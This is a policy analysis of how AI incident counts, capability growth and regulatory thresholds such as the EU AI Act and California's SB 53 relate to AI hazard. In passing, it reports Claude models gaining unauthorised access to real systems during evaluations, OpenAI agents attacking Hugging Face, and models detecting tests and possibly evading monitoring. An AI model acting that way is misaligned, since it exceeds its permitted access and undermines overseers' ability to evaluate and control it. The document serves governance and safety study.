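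Counts of reported AI incidents rarely track hazard. The number of incidents in a public database depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, how often someone notices the harm, and how often someone reports it. If entries double in a year while use triples, and noticing and reporting stay the same, then total harm has doubled but each use is a third less likely to cause harm. Neither conclusion holds if reporting rose because journalists became more interested in AI. Total harm matters to a government deciding how urgent a law is, while harm per use is better evidence of how models behave.

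Anthropic's search of its own records is unusually informative because the company disclosed how extensively it searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, among transcripts that the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding another incident of similar severity.

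Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The models' behaviour did not change between the two calculations, but in most of the added transcripts a model had little opportunity to break into anything. The lower rate is therefore almost no evidence of what a model would do with an open connection. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, where the model had such a connection, the rate was 9 in 43, or 21%.

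The January incident also stayed unnoticed for about seven months. Because of delays like this, any incident series undercounts its most recent months, which hides growth. If incidents are charted by date of discovery, a wider search exaggerates growth, because the old incidents it finds are counted as new. A government comparing 2025 with 2026 would have to correct for both effects.

Incident counts may also not reflect severity. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) cites an attack by hundreds of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as one of several increasingly concerning incidents. A database could record this attack as one incident or as hundreds. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided anything as severe partly through luck, and expects much worse incidents if progress continues and the industry does not give safety higher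 priority. If luck did play a part, a year without severe incidents would not be strong evidence of low hazard.

All four incidents in Anthropic's search happened during evaluations built by the same partner. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Fixing one partner's set-up could remove a large share of such incidents without making any model behave better. The error gave the models the opportunity to do harm, but a model that stopped once it realised that the systems were real would have done much less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company, including one about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later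 walked the letter back.

Reports of deliberate misuse are harder still to interpret. In a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. A count of blocked attempts would rise if more people tried or if the company got better at catching them. It would fall if would-be attackers moved to open-weight models, even though the hazard would then be greater, because the developers of those models cannot see how people use them.

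Counts of vulnerabilities are similarly ambiguous. They rise with the effort spent looking for flaws, as happened with Mythos Preview, and defenders reduce hazard when they fix the flaws they find, so the count could rise while hazard falls. A better measure would compare the time from a fix's publication to a working exploit with the time users take to install the fix, because this comparison changes with both attack and defence and doesn't depend on how many people use AI.

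In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track incidents in which an AI used in AI research subverts its instructions. They also propose that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps published only as industry-wide totals, which would make the record less dependent on what companies choose to disclose. To yield a growth rate, the reports would also have to include how much the AI was used and how widely the company searched for incidents. The existing counts are too small and too sensitive to search effort to estimate e.

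### Does hazard follow capability?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast AI affects society. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that safety-critical fields adopt innovations decades after they appear. If that is right, e is well below 1 for any harm that depends on organisations adopting AI, such as damage to a power grid by a model that its operator installed to run it.

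Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a program can check and its performance on open-ended work. When they tested whether agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. METR itself has found similar evidence for work that depends on judgment. A hazard that requires original research or months of managing people may therefore grow more slowly than time horizons on software tasks.

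The argument is much weaker for hacking. An exploit either works or doesn't, so an AI can practise and check its own results, which puts hacking on the fast side of the gap. Attackers also face few of the obstacles that slow down a hospital or a bank. They don't need a regulator's approval, and they can accept a high failure rate. Defenders, however, have to test updates and persuade people to install them. Slow organisations can therefore delay the benefits of AI while remaining exposed to its misuse, as the Firefox result suggests. Kapoor and colleagues' own recommendation fits this, since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

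Chan and colleagues also worry about the order in which advances arrive. Faster AI research could bring forward both attacks and defences, and one may be easier to speed up than the other. If forecasting improves first, it could help governments anticipate biological or chemical attacks before AI makes them easier. But safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure.

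A METR review supports the other side of the argument. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. If the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, it should rise as capability grows, unless safeguards or alignment improve enough to compensate.

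Their verdict is an expert judgment at one date, so it cannot show how steep the rise would be. Their review was also relatively light and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

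Anthropic's argument has a similar structure, starting with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them cause harm unnoticed. Its report also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The risk of loss of control therefore looks more like the threshold case than the smooth one. It could stay low through several doublings of the time horizon, then rise steeply once models can reliably evade monitoring.

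Developers can respond to such a rise. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. If companies slow capability growth whenever their models' behaviour gets worse, hazard will grow more slowly than you would expect from the capability trend alone. But if they respond only to incidents they happen to discover, they may slow down too late.

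Kapoor and colleagues and METR disagree less than they appear to, because they are mostly concerned with different harms. Organisational change can delay the effects of AI on medicine or employment by years. It does little to delay harm that begins inside an AI company, where staff give a new model real work long before the public can use it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

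## How the growth rates compare with the time that rules take

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took almost four years to go from a first legislative text to enforcement. California passed a law on frontier models and brought it into force in less than a year. Time horizons grew roughly 700-fold during the EU's process and tenfold during California's.

### Two laws and their timetables

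The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose AI. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws, added some on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left a later implementing act to specify how the requirements applied to these systems (*Council of EU*, 2022). Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act* dates the provisional agreement between the Council and the European Parliament to 9 December 2023 and final adoption to 21 May 2024.

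Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes using that year to hold technical talks with developers, most of whom had signed a voluntary code of practice. So the rules had some effect before they could be enforced. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, or have a model withdrawn.

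California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A state senator introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. METR's *Notes* lists a guide for lab staff that covers SB 53, the EU code of practice, and laws from New York and Illinois.

| Stage | Months | Doublings of training compute | Doublings of time horizon |
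|---|---|---|---|
| EU: proposal to first text on general-purpose AI | 19.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| EU: first text to entry into force | 19.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| EU: entry into force to duties applying | 12 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| EU: duties applying to enforcement | 12 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| **EU: first text to enforcement** | **43.9** | **8.4** | **9.5** |
| SB 53: introduction to signature | 8.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| SB 53: signature to taking effect | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
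| **SB 53: introduction to taking effect** | **11.8** | **2.3** | **3.3** |

The compute column uses a doubling time of 5.2 months throughout, though it is unclear whether that pace continued into 2026. For time horizons, the table uses METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days until October 2024, when Epoch AI says growth sped up, and 3.6 months after that. *METR time horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, but using that figure instead would barely change the totals. The table's time-horizon rates fit the models METR tested. They predict 6.7 doublings between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the measured horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings.

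California took somewhat longer than the table suggests. SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which a senator introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, the state took 23 months, and time horizons doubled 5.4 times in that period. SB 53 also requires less than the EU's rules do. It is mostly about disclosure, and companies are less likely to fight a duty to publish documents than a power to take their products off the market.

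The EU has meanwhile postponed another part of its Act, the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before these rules were due to apply, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It cites delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original date (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). If current rates hold, compute will double 3.1 times and time horizon 4.4 times during the 16-month delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and that the amendments only gave Brussels more time without fixing it.

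Amending an existing law can be much quicker than writing a new one. The same regulation bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, and the bans took effect on 2 December, less than five months later.

A rule can take legal effect before anyone is ready to enforce it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, days after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of that attack from a company's blog post. National governments were further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told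 the Commission which office would be their contact point.

### How compute thresholds age

Both laws use training compute to identify the models that need the most attention. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, while SB 53 applies above 10^26. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as growing compute pushes more models above it and better algorithms let models below it reach capabilities that once required more compute.

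When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, its threshold of 10^25 operations was about a fifth of what the largest known model, Gemini Ultra, had used in training. By August 2025, when the duties began to apply, it was a fiftieth of what Grok 4 had used. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow tenfold in about 17 months.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates how many models will exceed a given training compute threshold. It projects the size of the largest training run each year and assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest much as they have been since 2010.

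| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch counted only notable, publicly known models and counted each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model, are one entry. A law that treats every released variant as a separate model would cover more. With 36 evaluators, the EU would have about one for each of the 30 models in the median projection, but its own threshold is ten times lower than the projection's, so more models would fall under its rules.

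These projections are hard to compare with what happened because developers disclose so little. Epoch considered Grok 3, from February 2025, the first model above 10^26. The best new evidence is Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. Anthropic is only one company, but it is one of those that should cross the threshold repeatedly under a projection of the frontier, so the true number of models above it is probably closer to the conservative scenario than the aggressive one.

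The same disclosure shows that a threshold can also become outdated by missing frontier models. Some of those Claude models advanced the frontier, yet a law that starts at 10^26 would not cover them. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes an earlier, similar case at OpenAI, in which the model trained with less compute was the more capable one. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, with GPT-6 needing much more compute, because OpenAI could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly within a fixed budget.

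Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. If the compute it needs falls by a factor r each year, it will take 10^25 after

t = ln 10 / ln r

years. The rates below are the main estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

| Fall in compute needed per year | What the rate describes | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Historical gains in pretraining | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Progress at the frontier | 1.3 years |
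| 16 times | Catch-up, median estimate | 10 months |
| 60 times | Catch-up, highest headline estimate | 7 months |

The catch-up rates are the relevant ones for a threshold meant to stop a dangerous capability from spreading. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the training compute needed for the capability would fall below California's threshold almost immediately, and below the EU's within the time the EU took to go from an agreed text to enforcement.

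A regulator could reasonably update the threshold in either of two opposite directions. To keep covering the same capability, it would have to divide the threshold by three each year if efficiency triples annually. To keep covering only the largest few models, it would have to multiply the threshold by five each year. After two years the two thresholds would be 225 times apart. A rising threshold suits harms that come from the most capable models, such as loss of control, while a falling one suits misuse that needs only a good enough model, so updating a single threshold cannot address both for long.

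The EU has some flexibility. Its compute threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it without a new law. Designating such a model requires other evidence that it is dangerous, which means testing it.

### A threshold for the rate of progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for how fast AI is improving. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that two conditions must hold for the threshold to be met. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

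In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it might imminently meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic, read that study as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

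Including expected progress lets a company act before the evidence is complete, which shortens the governance lag. But it makes the company's own forecast the trigger, and outsiders can hardly dispute a forecast about models they have not seen.

Whether Anthropic would meet the threshold depends on the baseline. On Epoch's public scores, its models improved by about 13 points a year from early 2024 to September 2025 and by about 22 points a year after that, which is less than the 26 needed to double the earlier rate. For part of 2025, however, the rate was only about 9 points a year, and the later rate is well over twice that. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which rules out using the slower period as the baseline, but someone still has to decide how long a rate must last to count as sustained.

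Showing that AI is the cause is harder. Suppose training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and efficiency had been growing sixfold. For effective compute to double twice as often, efficiency alone would have to improve

2 + ln 5 / ln 6 ≈ 2.9

times as fast as before, because compute growth contributes nothing to the speed-up. Cotra gets a similar figure of 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to become more productive by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 because the easiest ideas go first, so that merely keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help.

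Anthropic's staff say they are about 12 times as productive with internal models, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a July 2026 note listed by METR, Thomas Kwa argued from the amount of code Anthropic's staff were merging that coding agents alone made its researchers more than twice as productive. The two figures are compatible because Kwa's is a lower limit for one kind of help a few months earlier. But the range between them is wide, and a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could attribute much of its progress to new chips, a larger training run or good luck.

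The company could also choose which results to count, since the threshold lies well inside METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the speed-up. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing. For such a threshold to bind a reluctant company, an outside body would have to choose the index and baseline in advance and see the unredacted data.

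### Limits on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes limits on the level of AI capability instead of its growth rate. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would adopt the same limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Pachocki argues that developers' methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict data, so progress in prediction is central to progress in AI. A loss threshold also avoids one weakness of compute thresholds. If a better algorithm produces the same model with a tenth of the operations, the compute falls without any change in the loss. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter from METR who considers loss a better basis than compute for this reason, though not necessarily the right one.

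According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a higher loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

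Kaplan also warns that companies can change the number by changing their training data or the format of the test. A developer could train on more text resembling the test, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and make up the difference later. The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica notes that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Their models might improve very quickly once the limit rose.

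The time between limits depends on the growth rate. Cotra, Denain and a colleague fitted two slopes to OpenAI's data, one for the period before February 2026 and one for the period since. If the limits were 0.05 apart, the company would have taken two years and three months to get from one to the next at the earlier rate, and would take less than four months at the later one. Researchers would have to reach each monitoring milestone just as quickly or the company would have to stop, which is presumably what the limits are meant to ensure.

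A shared limit would also need a shared test, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures are not comparable. An outside evaluator could run every company's base models on the same secret text and report loss per character instead of per token, so that differences between tokenizers would not affect the results. The evaluator would need access to base models, which companies guard closely, and the test would still not measure the effects of reinforcement learning.

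Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, of how well a model can evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one. But the measure of evasion depends on models behaving normally during tests, and they may not. In research that METR published in November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake. Pachocki's monitoring milestones would have the same problem.

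### A fixed wait between models

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The delay is part of proposed legislation that would also require risk assessments and outside testing. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days can be set without measuring a growth rate. It starts when the developer has the model, so it does not depend on how quickly a legislature can respond to each new one. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the wait lasts 0.5 to 0.8 of a doubling time, and time horizons would normally grow 1.5- to 1.8-fold over that period.

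The effect on the pace of research is harder to estimate. If a company built a much stronger model every six months and made no progress while it waited, a 90-day wait would cut its pace by a third. In practice, its researchers would keep working with the previous model, so the slowdown would be smaller. It would be largest if AI were doing most of the research and each new model were much better at it than the last, the situation that worries Amodei.

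The time may be too short for a thorough investigation. METR's study of Anthropic took 78 days of work inside the company, which is longer than the shorter wait and almost as long as the longer one. The study was not meant to clear a particular model for use. Evaluators already embedded in a company could work faster, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

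Such a law would have to define "much stronger". If the threshold were a gain of 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company could build a series of models 4 points apart and never have to wait. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait. It would also have to define what counts as helping to build a model. A ban on writing training code would be easy to check in usage logs, but a researcher could still ask the new model for ideas, or use it to generate training data for an older model that is allowed to help.

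### The lag in measurement

Measurement adds a further delay to any rule that depends on it. If progress on the Epoch index doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the extra gain would take about two and a half months to exceed the 3-point error on a single score. It would take longer to be confident that the change was more than one good model.

Tests also stop measuring progress well as models improve, and MMLU is a typical example. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, a gain of less than 4 points in two years. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Anyone relying on MMLU alone would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, when it was speeding up.

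METR's version 1.1 tasks stayed useful for less time, and by May 2026 they were unreliable above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues published results from a replacement on 20 November. Over those six months, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have roughly tripled without a reliable public measurement. A regulator whose rule applied at, for example, a 30-hour horizon could have missed models reaching that threshold.

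The gap is likely to widen if evaluators keep using human working time. Timing a month-long task means paying people to work on it for a month. Timing three people on each of 30 such tasks would take about 15,000 hours, six times as much as METR's original study. Hiring more people would spread out those hours but wouldn't shorten each attempt. If a task takes more than 3.6 months of full-time work, or about 600 hours, the horizon will double before anyone finishes it. On the current trend, starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the best models' horizon would reach 600 hours in early 2028. Evaluators would then have to rely on experts' estimates of how long tasks take, as METR already does for most of its longest ones, or use another unit.

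### Acting early or building resilience

Uncertainty about growth rates is a weak reason for a legislature as slow as the EU's to wait. If a new law took 44 months, time horizons would grow about 77-fold in the meantime if they doubled every 7 months, and about 4,700-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months. In either case, the law would apply to AI very different from what its drafters had seen. Starting early matters most for irreversible harms, such as the release of dangerous open weights.

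If-then commitments require a company or government to act once AI passes a certain threshold. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, points out that they are compatible with many views about how fast AI will progress. If progress is slow, AI does not pass the threshold and the rule imposes little burden. But these commitments depend on accurate evaluations, and Open Philanthropy did not consider capability evaluations on track to fill that role. The record of 2026 supports that judgment. The commitments also need a threshold that will still make sense when it matters, and the compute thresholds show how soon one can go out of date.

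The AI Act also illustrates the case for waiting. The Commission drafted it before general-purpose models were a major product, and legislators had to add rules for them halfway through the legislative process. The EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses two years after they became law, partly because the standards companies needed to comply did not exist. Rules written too early can waste effort on the wrong problem, and legislators may be reluctant to reopen a law they have just finished.

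Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would put more effort into resilience. Installing security updates faster, backing up critical systems and training people to respond to attacks would be useful whether time horizons double every 3.6 or 7 months. Much of this would be worth doing without AI, so little effort would be wasted if forecasts of AI progress proved wrong. But replacing old software in hospitals and power grids takes years, and a government that delays this work will be no better prepared than one that delays a law. Resilience also protects less against harm that begins inside an AI company.

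There is a stronger case for acting early to give regulators trained staff, access to unreleased models and reports of serious incidents, because these are useful whichever growth trend turns out to be correct. Numerical thresholds depend on the growth rate, so they are better placed in rules that regulators can change within months. The EU's power to demand access to a model took effect within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face only because legislators had started work on general-purpose AI in 2022. If they had waited for such an incident, the same process would have taken until about March 2030.
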